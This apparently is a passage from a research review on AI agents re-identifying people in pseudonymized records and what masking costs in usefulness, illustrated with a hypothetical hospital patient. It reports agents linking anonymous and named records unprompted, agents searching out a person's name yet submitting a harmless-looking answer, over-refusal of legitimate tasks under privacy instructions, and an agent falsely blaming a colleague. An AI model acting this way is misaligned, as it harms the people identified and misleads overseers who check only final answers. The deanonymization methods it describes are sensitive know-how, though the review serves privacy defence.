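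These rates are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who links a forum account to a professional profile has little reason to be careful in their posts. Everyone in the main tests also had a match to find. When most people have none, false matches pile up:

precision = πC / (πC + πE + (1 − π)F)

Precision here is the share of the attacker's matches that are correct, and π is the share of people who have a true match in the collection. C is the share of those people whom the attacker matches correctly, and E is the share whom the attacker matches to someone else. F is the share of people without a true match whom the attacker matches to somebody anyway.

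Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 50% of the people who have a match, and gives a wrong name for 2% of them and for 2% of the people who have no match. If everyone has a match, 96% of the attacker's answers are right, but that falls to 20% if only one person in 100 has a match.

An attacker can accept only the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9% of the people who had one, and 90% of its answers would be right. This estimate is shaky because it holds only if the method wrongly matches no more than about one in a million of the people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people.

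### Scientists in redacted interviews

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) looked at the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that discussed published work, and an agent with web search looked for the publications. The agent rated seven matches as very likely, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

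Finding a paper doesn't always identify the scientist, since most papers have several authors. But some of the matches were theses, which have only one author. In several interviews, it took details from more than one answer to identify the project, and the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out those details.

Li told Anthropic about the matches. The company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and it described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

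Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the participants in 33 of the same interviews and believe they named nine scientists correctly. Their agent also named two people whose academic profiles contradicted the transcripts. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check any of these results, because the true names are not public.

Six matches are 25% of 24 interviews but only about 5% of 125. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 probable matches, or 3.4%. It counted a match only if at least three of four runs produced the same person. The rate was higher for scientists than for other workers, probably because scientists publish detailed accounts of their work.

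### Two film ratings

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested how little information an agent needs to identify someone. They used film ratings that Netflix had published, without customers' names, for a contest. Researchers had shown in the 2000s that someone who knows a few of a customer's ratings can often find that customer's record, but they had to design matching software to do it.

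Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 customers at random and copied a few ratings from one customer's record. They gave each rating a 50% chance of changing by one star and moved each date by up to 21 days. The agent received these altered ratings and all 1,000 records, and had to find the record they came from. It had no web access, and they instructed it only to compare films, ratings, dates and general patterns.

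| Ratings known | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.2% | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 98.3% |

The last column slightly understates how well the older method works, because it allows date differences of only up to 14 days, and Ko and colleagues had moved some dates by up to 21. With a tolerance of 21 days, the older method found 60.2% of customers from two ratings. GPT-5 still did much better, mainly because it used weak evidence, such as how close the dates were, to choose between similar customers. Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved, and its results from two ratings varied widely between samples.

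This links records without naming anyone, because the Netflix records contain no names. Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could name people from search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose 40 promising histories, which repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests but didn't contain the searcher's own name. The agent, which had web search, named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. Identifying someone from a typical history would be harder. But once a name is attached to a history, any searches about illness, debt or a family crisis become part of a record about that person.

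Everyday chatbot conversations revealed less. Ko and colleagues masked the names in 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained personal details, and the agent identified one person. The researchers could confirm the match because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people.

### When nobody asks for a match

In all these tests, someone told the agent to find a person or a record. Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether agents link people when a user wants something else.

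Each case has two tables of ten people each, one identified and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five kinds of detail, two of which are distinctive enough to reveal the match. In one case, the first table lists customers and their purchases, and the second lists anonymous product reviewers. In one version of this case, the user asks whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In another, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables, and in a third, to find a particular customer among the reviewers.

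Ko and colleagues ran 60 cases of each version, with and without an instruction not to link people. The table shows how often the agent identified the person who appeared in both datasets.

| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| The same, with the instruction | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| Anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
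| The same, with the instruction | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| A particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| The same, with the instruction | 20% | 2% | 3% |

GPT-5 found the match in 85% of cases when the user asked for it, so its 13% result doesn't reflect a lack of skill. It seems to have been less likely than Claude 4.5 to look for a match.

The 77% for Claude 4.5 is not a good estimate of the rate in a hospital, because ten rows are easy to compare and every case was certain to contain one match. The ordinary task may also have encouraged linkage. Ko and colleagues discarded any task that an agent could complete with only one of the tables, so matching the rows was a natural way to begin. But real work often has the same structure. An analyst who receives two files about overlapping groups of people will usually try to join them.

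Unprompted linkage matters more for pseudonymization than the deliberate attacks. A hospital can withhold data from people it distrusts and make a researcher promise not to identify patients, but it has to give the data to the agent that does the work. If that agent links records as a by-product, the intended recipient re-identifies the patient, although no person decided to do so.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether shift workers return to hospital more often than other patients. She gives an agent pseudonymized discharge letters and a sick-leave list from the port that still contains names. One letter describes [PERSON_1] as a harbor pilot, and only one harbor pilot on the list took sick leave. The agent may then write in its analysis notes that [PERSON_1] appears to be Helen Marsh. The trace would then show her name next to her diagnosis, and the model provider would have received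 both. The researcher may never notice, because she asked only for a comparison between groups.

### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 date from 2025 and are much less capable than the models of late 2026. Wen and Li tested several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run.

The study started with 822 real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person about AI at work. Reviewers then removed all people's names and other details that pointed directly to the speaker, such as the title of a film the speaker had directed. Thirty people who tried to tell these interviews from real ones did no better than chance.

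When Wen and Li asked agents to name the speakers, the five best setups each succeeded in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The agents were also fairly good at judging when they were right. In the six strongest setups, between 89% and 97% of the names the agent gave with high confidence were correct. An attacker could therefore ignore the other answers and check very little by hand.

Without web search, Kimi K3 and two other downloadable models still named 15% to 28% of the speakers, presumably from what they had learned in training. With search, the hard part was finding the right page, and once the speaker's name appeared in a search result, the agents answered correctly 91% of the time.

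Masking more names helped only a little. After Wen and Li ran Microsoft's Presidio over 143 interviews, Kimi K3's success rate at identifying the speakers fell from 97% to 85%. Several models had identified the speakers in most of these interviews before this masking. The speakers were identifiable mostly from ordinary wording, such as a description of a job together with a project and the years it lasted.

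Identification rates varied greatly by occupation. On average, the setups confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, perhaps because many actors share the same credits while a professor's research is more distinctive. Everyone in the test had chosen to appear in public, so 48% would be far too high an estimate for the general population.

Data other than text is also at risk. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) reports that a group of agents fully identified 18 of 43 people from records of their movements.

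In all of these newer tests, the agents were told to identify someone. The results suggest that current agents are better at this than those in InferLink, but they don't show whether current agents are more likely to do it unprompted.

### Telling an agent not to identify people

In InferLink, the instruction not to link people nearly stopped linkage during ordinary analysis, but it also made the agents somewhat less useful. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 97% to 92% for Claude 4.5, from 87% to 77% for GPT-5, and from 82% to 75% for o4-mini. The drop was much larger when the user had asked for a particular customer. Claude 4.5's completion rate then fell from 99% to 45%, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the agent also refusing legitimate work.

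The instruction fitted the test closely. It told the agent to expect one identified file and one anonymous file, and forbade it to match them by shared details. A hospital that only tells its agent to respect patients' privacy should expect less protection.

Wen and Li tried a more general instruction, which told agents not to identify anyone or do anything that could help to. On the same 143 interviews, the average success rate of 12 setups fell from 75% to 22%, but the models differed enormously:

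| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% |

This test was harder than InferLink's ordinary analysis because the agents' task was still to name the speaker. They had to choose between two contradictory orders, a choice that an agent summarizing a discharge letter would not face.

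More worryingly, in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already returned it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name, yet the speaker's name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. In one run, an agent made eight searches, two of them for the speaker's real name, and then submitted an empty answer. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person in detail, for example by job, employer and field of research.

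If an agent did this with Helen Marsh's letter, the doctor would see a harmless summary, but Marsh's name would still be in the trace and the search company would have received a query about her. A hospital that checks only final answers would miss this, so it also has to check the agent's searches and their results.

### How far does this apply to hospital records?

Most patients have far less information on the web that could be matched to their records than a scientist or a filmmaker does. Helen Marsh's drug doses, for example, probably appear nowhere outside her medical files. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which language models identified many people from Wikipedia text but struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions. Hospital letters are probably more like the court decisions, because both mostly describe private people.

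None of these studies gave an agent real hospital letters and access to the web, so they can't show what share of patients it could name. For someone with high blood pressure and no stated occupation, the chance of being named is probably close to zero. Helen Marsh is more exposed because the port may list its pilots online, and she may have written publicly about her illness or raised money for research on it.

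In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an agent answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. It also wrote reports on volunteers, who rated them as highly accurate and estimated that a person would have needed a median of 30 hours to produce one. Some reports contained home addresses or relatives that the volunteers thought nobody could find. The agent was given a name, so it didn't have to work out who someone was. But a colleague who suspects that a letter is about Helen Marsh could check its details against such a report.

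#### The hospital's own files

A hospital's pseudonymized records match its named records much more closely than they match information on the web, because both sets contain the same diagnoses, drugs and dates. The 9% success rate that Morris and colleagues reported depended on having named records like these.

In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's messages narrow down who a patient is. They replayed real emergency visits from a de-identified US hospital dataset. In the simulated hospital, a small local model handled each case and consulted larger models outside. It was told to leave out registration details and to give age ranges instead of exact ages, but the outside models asked follow-up questions, and it often answered them. Another language model then extracted the medical and demographic facts from the messages, and the researchers counted how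 many of the dataset's 205,504 patients matched those facts.

When Google's Gemma 4 was the local model, the facts it disclosed matched ten or fewer patients in 48% of visits. When Wang and colleagues combined the messages from all of a patient's visits, the facts matched ten or fewer people for 92% of patients, and only one person for at least half of them. A provider could combine messages this way if a patient's stand-in stayed the same from visit to visit. After special training, the local model disclosed so little that no patient's facts matched so few people.

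Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated the same process with 133,262 artificial patients. They revealed up to 11 broad facts about each patient, one at a time, such as decade of age, sex and main diagnosis, none of which was on the Safe Harbor list. By the end, 79.9% of patients were in a group of fewer than five with the same facts, and 64.6% were unique. Half of the patients whose group shrank below five reached that point within seven facts, or within four when the rarest facts came first.

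Neither study identified anyone by name. To do that, an outsider would need a list of named patients with the same medical details, and the groups of matching patients would be larger in a city of several million. A model provider normally has no such list, but an agent working inside the hospital might, if it can open billing files or an appointment calendar that still shows real names. InferLink is closer to this situation than the web searches are, because the agent receives both the pseudonymized record and the named one during its work.

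#### Limiting what the agent can compare

Restricting access is therefore likely to protect patients more reliably than an instruction. An agent without web search or access to named records can match Helen Marsh's letter only against what the model learned in training. For tasks that require web search, a hospital could also rewrite the identifying passages, an approach that *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tests.

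The mediator offers only limited protection here. Suppose the agent searches for information on Takayasu arteritis and work at sea, and finds an article about Helen Marsh. The mediator finds her name in its mapping table and replaces it with [PERSON_1] before the agent reads the page. The replacement hides her name but confirms that the article is about the patient in the letter. If the article also mentions her street or her husband, the agent can link those facts to [PERSON_1]. To prevent this, the mediator would have to use new stand-ins for names in search results, or block the page.

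## How much usefulness does an agent lose when identities are hidden?

An agent loses fairly little when each person keeps a separate pseudonym and the mediator restores exact values for the tools that need them. It loses much more when software deletes names or removes words that never identified anyone. Most of the evidence comes from asking older models single questions, because few researchers have measured whole tasks with tool calls.

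### What a stand-in can destroy

Redaction makes Helen Marsh and Dr. Pryce indistinguishable, and placeholders can make one person look like several. A tianpan.co blog post, *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through*, describes systems that issue a new label every time a name appears. Helen Marsh's letter names her three times and her doctor twice. With such a system, the agent would read that [NAME_1] has Takayasu arteritis, [NAME_2] takes methotrexate and [NAME_5] needs a follow-up visit. It might not realize that one person is taking both drugs, so it could miss the dangerous interaction.

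A record number written in two ways can get two stand-ins, just as "Dr. Weber" and "Kay Weber" can. If Helen Marsh's number is written as 447-1902 in an older clinic note, it may get a second stand-in there, and the agent would have no reason to connect an allergy listed in that note with her.

A placeholder also prevents the model from using what it knows about a place or an employer. If the letter mentioned a fever after a trip to Lagos, a doctor would think of malaria, but [CITY_1] gives the agent no reason to. A surrogate such as Oslo is worse because it makes malaria seem unlikely. Similarly, the name of a shipyard where she once worked might suggest asbestos exposure.

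An agent can't do arithmetic on amounts, as well as dates, when placeholders replace them. If the software hides test results, the agent can't tell whether Helen Marsh's kidneys are getting worse, and the kidneys clear methotrexate from the body. A detector that mistook "once a week" for a date and hid it could do even more harm, since taking methotrexate every day can be fatal.

Identifiers can also contain clinically useful information. When the mediator replaces "Ms. Marsh" with [PERSON_1] and her birth date with [DATE_1], it hides that she is a woman of 37. Methotrexate can cause severe birth defects, so the summary for her family doctor should probably mention contraception, but the agent no longer has the facts that would prompt this. Ancestry also matters for some drugs. Before prescribing carbamazepine for epilepsy, doctors test many patients of Asian ancestry for a gene variant that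 makes a life-threatening skin reaction more likely. An agent may infer ancestry from a patient's name, though names are a poor guide to it, and a surrogate name from another part of the world would then mislead the agent.

### Five models on eleven tests

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, asked five models 6,210 questions, once as written and once with values replaced by numbered placeholders. Their software restored the original values in the answers before scoring them. The eleven tests included school science, medical exams, translation and a retrieval test called RGB, in which the model uses a set of documents, some of them irrelevant, to answer questions.

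The table gives each model's average score out of 100 and how many points it lost. The last column leaves out RGB.

| Model | Original text | Loss on all eleven tests | Loss without RGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.9 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50.0 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Teuken-7B | 28.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

RGB accounts for more than half of the loss for most of the models. GPT-4o mini's score on it fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. RGB questions came with an average of 79 mentions of names, places and similar details, 35 of them distinct. Deußer and colleagues think the model needs these details to combine information from several documents, but they didn't check how many errors came from poor reasoning and how many from the software failing to restore a value. The result still matters for agents because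 searching through documents is a large part of their work.

The losses depend on more than the number of hidden details. A test of multi-step reasoning had 67 mentions of hidden details per question, nearly as many as RGB, but the models lost at most three points on it. Medical exam questions had only two or three, yet scores fell by three to seven points. On a test of common misconceptions, four of the five models did better with placeholders, perhaps because familiar names prompt them to repeat false claims from their training data.

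Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models lose more performance when identities are hidden because they rely more on specific names. The scores support this only weakly. Teuken scored zero on the school science test even with the original text, so its score there could not fall. All five models lost a similar share of their original score, between 8% and 11%. The models date from 2024 and gave single answers without using tools, so the claim remains untested on current agents.

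#### Numbered placeholders lose less than blanks

Deußer and colleagues also compared masking techniques, using GPT-4o mini on three of the tests. The clearest differences appeared in multi-step reasoning, where the model has to keep track of several characters through a long story:

| What the model read | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.73 |
| Numbered placeholders | 0.70 |
| Category labels without numbers, such as [CITY] | 0.58 |
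| Redacted text | 0.52 |

The original text scored 0.70 on the same test in the study's main results, so this model lost between zero and three points with numbered placeholders and about 20 points with redaction. Some of the redaction loss comes from scoring, because the scoring program expected the original names and nobody can restore a name from a blank.

Telling the model about the masking made no clear difference. Deußer and colleagues tried a short and a long notice, both warning that some context might be missing. They didn't explain in either notice that the same number always stands for the same person or place, so a hospital could still test whether a clearer explanation helps.

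#### Masking words that identify nobody

Some of the loss comes from changes that don't protect anyone's identity. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders, and the model chose the wrong answer. In another question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but the software hid both amounts and the model concluded that the euro had fallen. The software also changed "his wife" in a medical question to an invented woman's name, which removed the fact that the couple were married.

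The scoring was also unreliable, with errors that can make masking look better than it is. In the same medical question, the software hid three of the four protein classes offered as answers. The model favored the only one left visible, and the scoring program marked this correct although the answer key listed a different one. In a question about Mars, the program rejected the right answer because the model had written it out in full, but accepted the letter "D" alone in the masked version.

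Deußer and colleagues present five such examples but don't count how often each problem occurred, so it's unclear from their study how much of the 6.9-point loss came from over-masking. The school science test's questions contain almost no personal data, yet Llama lost five points on it and Qwen lost four. Over-masking, scoring errors and chance probably explain nearly all of those losses.

A detector could easily make this mistake in Helen Marsh's letter, because Takayasu arteritis is named after a Japanese eye doctor. If the letter said "[PERSON_3] arteritis", the agent might think of giant cell arteritis, a similar disease that affects people over 50. Her age would help the agent tell the two apart, but [DATE_1] hides that too.

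### Clinical facts that disappear with the names

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) measured how often de-identification tools remove medical information by mistake. They used 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They tested three tools on each collection and, for each tool, randomly sampled 500 words that it had wrongly removed or changed. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each change affected the clinical content, for example by removing a dose or the word "stop" from "stop smoking".

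The third column shows the share of sampled errors that mattered clinically. The last column estimates the loss in an average document by multiplying that share by the tool's total number of errors.

| Documents | Tool | Errors that mattered | Clinically relevant words lost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 4% | 4 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 3% | 4 |
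| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 18% | 2 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 89% | 14 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 53% | 4 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50% | 13 |

Llama probably lost the fewest clinical words in the referral letters. It had the highest share of harmful errors, but it made far fewer errors in total, with 2,404 compared with 29,609 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. About two-thirds of the other tools' sampled errors in these letters removed details of staff or clinics, which Aghakasiri and colleagues had told people to leave in. Llama had an advantage here because the researchers had refined its instructions on some of the same letters.

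Even 14 words is only about 1% of an average discharge summary. But physicians judged that 68% to 87% of the clinically relevant changes, depending on the tool and collection, could affect diagnosis or treatment.

Aghakasiri and colleagues also built an automatic check, in which a language model compares short passages before and after de-identification. By this measure, 90% to 95% of the clinical information in the referral letters survived. The true figure could be lower, because the model missed 29% to 46% of the clinically relevant changes in a set of letters that people had also checked.

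An earlier automatic measure compares the diagnosis codes that software assigns to the two versions. It misses even more, because a change to a patient's family status or job can affect treatment without changing the diagnosis. For example, if one version left out that Helen Marsh is a harbor pilot, her diagnosis code would stay the same.

The study's rules also leave out some losses. Removing a patient's age counts as clinically relevant but removing a test date does not, so hiding the day Dr. Pryce added trimethoprim would probably not count. The study measured what disappeared from the documents, not whether a model gave worse answers afterwards. An agent may be able to recover a missing word from the rest of the letter or from another record.

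### When the recipient asks follow-up questions

An agent may also have to hide facts from the people it writes to. Suppose Helen Marsh needs a morning off to visit the clinic, and her own assistant asks her manager for it. The assistant could give no reason, say she has a personal matter, or invent a training course.

*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in 792 scenarios with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper uses "pseudonymization" to mean giving an invented reason. Unlike an agent behind a mediator, these agents knew the private facts and had to keep them from the recipient, played by a language model that asked two follow-up questions. Another model then tried to infer the facts from the conversation, scoring 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 for the right category.

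| Reply | Usefulness kept | Private facts inferred | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0.29 | 6.2 points |
| Suppression (say nothing about it) | 87% | 0.16 | 8.3 points |
| Generalization (stay vague) | 85% | 0.24 | 11.8 points |
| Pseudonymization (give a false detail) | 98.5% | 0.22 | 3.9 points |

Pseudonymization had the best combined score for privacy and usefulness, 0.764, compared with 0.730 for suppression and 0.664 for generalization. It beat suppression on usefulness, although suppression revealed less. Generalization did worse than no protection, which scored 0.694. Xiao and colleagues suggest that vague replies sound evasive and invite further questions, and that the agent's answers then move back toward the truth. A specific false reason gives the recipient little cause to ask for more.

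The usefulness score has a serious weakness for medical work. It measures whether the reply achieves the user's goal and satisfies the recipient, so a convincing falsehood can get full marks. In one of the study's examples, a user's partner asks about a colleague, James Peterson, who had been disciplined for leaking project details. The agent replies that it was really Michael Torres, and scores 5 out of 5 for usefulness. The reply also breaks the study's rule that an agent may invent details only about the user.

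Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that specific stand-ins help a conversation run smoothly, but their study excludes medical settings where treatment depends on accurate facts. A letter that gave Helen Marsh's family doctor a plausible false diagnosis would be worse than one with an obvious gap, so a hospital would have to restore the real information before a message reached anyone who relies on it.

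### Whole tasks with tool calls

Few studies measure the loss over a whole agent task, and none described here covers a task like Helen Marsh's discharge, which involves a summary, a drug check and a booking. The closest is the test by Li and colleagues, in which an agent wrote programs to answer questions about hospital records. The table shows how often those programs ran successfully.

| Model | Original records | Placeholders without restoration | Placeholders with restoration |
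|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.8% | 59.3% | 92.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.5% | 44.8% | 87.5% |

Placeholders lowered scores by five to seven points when the mediator could restore the original values and by 38 to 50 points when it couldn't. When the mediator replaced whole fields, MiniMax's programs ran 47% of the time but gave the right answer only 6% of the time. In most cases where a program ran but returned a wrong answer, no error message would have warned the user.

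Restoring the original values isn't enough if the agent can't tell what a placeholder refers to. Xia and Park compared types of placeholder on synthetic tasks and on 160 tasks adapted from a simulated company. On the adapted tasks, four models picked the right file or folder in 90% to 95% of cases with the original text and in 88% to 95% with stand-ins that kept the useful parts of file paths. With ordinary typed placeholders they picked correctly in only 27% to 37% of cases, and with generic labels they never did. These figures measure only the choice of file or folder, not whether the agent would have finished the job.

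Recognizing the same detail in different forms also has a large effect. In *PrivacyGuard*, Yuan and Li (2026) tested agents that operate Android phones, where a name or number may look different from one screen to the next. Their system links all forms of a detail to the same stand-in. On tasks that depended on such references, completion rose from 8 of 30 to 17 of 30 in one setup and from 7 to 20 in another, though at least a third of the tasks still failed in each.

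Agents that work from screenshots also need to see the layout. *PriMobiBench* (2026) measured how consistently phone agents chose the right action. Coarse masking reduced one agent's score from 0.862 to 0.627. Masking individual items on the screen did less damage, reducing another agent's score from 0.943 to 0.801.

The amount of information hidden is a poor predictor of how much usefulness an agent loses. In a *GUIGuard-Bench* experiment, an Android agent did worse when medium-risk details were covered (28.5% of all the private information) than when low-risk details were covered (63%). Letting the agent see the details it needed for the task improved its results but did not fully restore them, largely because the detector still covered some of those details by mistake.

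#### Placeholders and false values in an agent's final action

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) compared placeholders with realistic false values on 200 tasks. The agent received the record of a partly completed task and had to produce the final action, such as sending a message. A small language model rated the action's helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| What the agent received | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
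|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| Typed placeholders | 2.10 to 2.25 | 1.40 to 1.94 |
| Realistic false values | 1.69 | 1.43 |
| Coded stand-ins, restored at the last step | 2.26 | 2.19 |

Restoring the real values at the last step limited the loss to 0.16 points for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama. With Qwen, realistic false values did much worse than placeholders because the agent acted on the false information. Maier and colleagues had found that the better choice depends on the task. These results favor placeholders for an agent that has to take an action.

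Llama, the larger model, lost more than Qwen in every masked version. Size may not be the reason, because the two models come from different companies and Llama 3.3 is older. Both are also much less capable than the agents of late 2026. A more capable agent might look up a missing date in another record, or it might fill the gap with a confident guess.

A hospital would therefore have to test its own agent with the mediator switched on. According to tianpan.co, teams often test an agent on real data and then run it on masked data, so the system they test is not the one they use. For Helen Marsh's letter, a fair test would run the same discharge task on the original and pseudonymized records, then compare the drug warnings, the summary and the appointment.

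## What can be hidden beyond names, and at what cost?

After a mediator replaces every name and number in Helen Marsh's letter, the model can still read that a harbor pilot has Takayasu arteritis. To hide such details, a hospital can rewrite them, add noise to them, generalize them or withhold the letter from the agent. Rewriting made people much harder to identify in one study, but it removes facts that doctors often need. A medical task that depends on those facts requires the full record, so the hospital has to protect the computer that processes it instead.

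### Rewriting the identifying passages

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* describes AURA, a system from May 2026 that works in three stages:

1. A language model with web search lists the details that could identify the person. The list always covers eight attributes, such as age, occupation and location, and the model adds others that are peculiar to the text.
2. A model guesses these facts from the text and rewrites the text to prevent the guesses. It repeats this up to five times. AURA then compares the result with the original and masks every passage that changed.
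3. The model writes four sets of replacements for the masked passages and leaves everything else word for word. AURA attacks each version again, scores how much useful content it lost and picks the safest. It considers usefulness only to break ties.

In Helen Marsh's letter, "harbor pilot" might become "transport worker" and "Takayasu arteritis" might become "a long-term illness".

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of the interviews Anthropic had published. An agent had already traced each interview to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three agents with web search then tried to identify the speakers from the altered interviews. The table shows how many of the 53 each agent identified.

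| Protection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio (masks names and similar details) | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One request to a model to rewrite the text | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Earlier system that rewrites repeatedly | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

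Much of AURA's advantage came from searching for unusual details. When AURA used GPT-4.1 and only the eight fixed attributes, the agents identified 8 to 14 speakers, and AURA kept almost the same amount of information (72.7%). The fixed list would cover Helen Marsh's occupation but not her diagnosis.

These results don't guarantee that a rewritten text is safe. With only 53 interviews, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 7%. The attacking agents were also older than the best ones Wen and Li tested.

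The last column is also less reassuring for a hospital than for an interview study, because facts about the person matter most in a medical record. The column counts pairs of facts, one about the speaker and one about how the speaker uses AI, and a pair counts as kept only if a model can recover both. AURA kept 96% to 98% of the facts about AI use but only 70% to 75% of the facts about the speakers.

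Rewriting can introduce errors too. People who compared rewritten passages with the originals found false information in 13% of the rewrites. One rewrite described a doctoral student who was close to finishing as someone who had recently finished a research project. A similar error in Helen Marsh's letter could turn a drug that Dr. Pryce plans to stop into one he has already stopped.

AURA's first stage also needs the original text. In the tests, outside services ran the models, including the Qwen models that a hospital could download. A hospital that wanted to keep the letter from outside companies would have to run every stage itself. Even then, the web searches could reveal details about Helen Marsh to the search company.

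### Adding noise to numbers

Unlike AURA, differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A program satisfies it if every possible output is almost as likely for one true value as for another, so the output reveals little about which value was true. A number called ε (epsilon) limits how much these probabilities can differ. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

The strict form applies this limit to every pair of values. An age of 37 would have to produce nearly the same outputs as an age of 90, which would make the result almost useless. Metric differential privacy loosens the limit as the values get further apart:

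Pr(y | x) ≤ e^(ε × |x − x′|) × Pr(y | x′)

Here x and x′ are two possible true values, and y is the value the program sends. Only nearby ages remain hard to tell apart.

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues combine this method with encryption in *Prϵϵmpt*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their system, Preempt, divides sensitive values into those the model only needs to recognize and those it has to reason about.

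#### Encrypting values of which only the format matters

A model needs to recognize a record number as such, but it doesn't need the real value. Preempt uses format-preserving encryption, which turns such a value into another of the same format. For example, the US social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. The hospital can recover the original with the secret key, so it needs no mapping table. Two record numbers also never receive the same stand-in. But Helen Marsh's encrypted number could be another patient's real one, which is the same danger that surrogates pose in a booking call.

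Keeping the format of the original values helps the model. GPT-4 answered all 31 factual questions correctly when Preempt had encrypted the values but kept their format. It answered 24 correctly when the stand-ins had the wrong format, such as a postal code with too many digits, and 22 when they were random strings.

#### Adding noise to Helen Marsh's age

Preempt adds noise to values such as ages and amounts of money. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, describe the rule that its published code uses for money. Applied to Helen Marsh's age of 37, the rule would choose each age y from 0 to 99 with a probability proportional to

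e^(−ε × |37 − y| / 2)

With ε = 0.5, the program has a 12% chance of sending her true age, a 75% chance of sending an age within five years of it, and a 7% chance of sending one that is off by more than ten years.

The chance that it sends 41 is 4.6% if she is 37, 5.9% if she is 38 and 0.2% if she is 57. A provider that receives 41 therefore can't tell whether she is 37 or 38 but can be fairly sure that she isn't 57. The formula limits the ratio between the probabilities for 37 and 38 to e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the actual ratio is about 1.3.

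This protection weakens if the program draws new noise each time the agent needs the age. A single answer is typically off by 5.6 years, but the average of 16 answers is off by 1.4. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that, under the classic definition, the privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of queries. After 16 queries, ε rises from 0.5 to 8, and the probabilities for 37 and 38 may differ by a factor of almost 3,000.

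Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, measured this effect with data from a US health survey. As the number of queries rose from 1 to 16, an attacker's average error in estimating the true values fell from 21.8% to 6.2%. Their remedy, RootGuard, adds noise to each value once and reuses the stored result for every answer, so the attacker learned nothing new from further queries.

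RootGuard also calculates related values from the noisy ones. If a service asks for a patient's height, weight and body mass index, RootGuard calculates the index from the noisy height and weight. Calculating the true index and adding separate noise to it would give the attacker another clue. For some common medical formulas, such clues can multiply the effective ε by more than 100.

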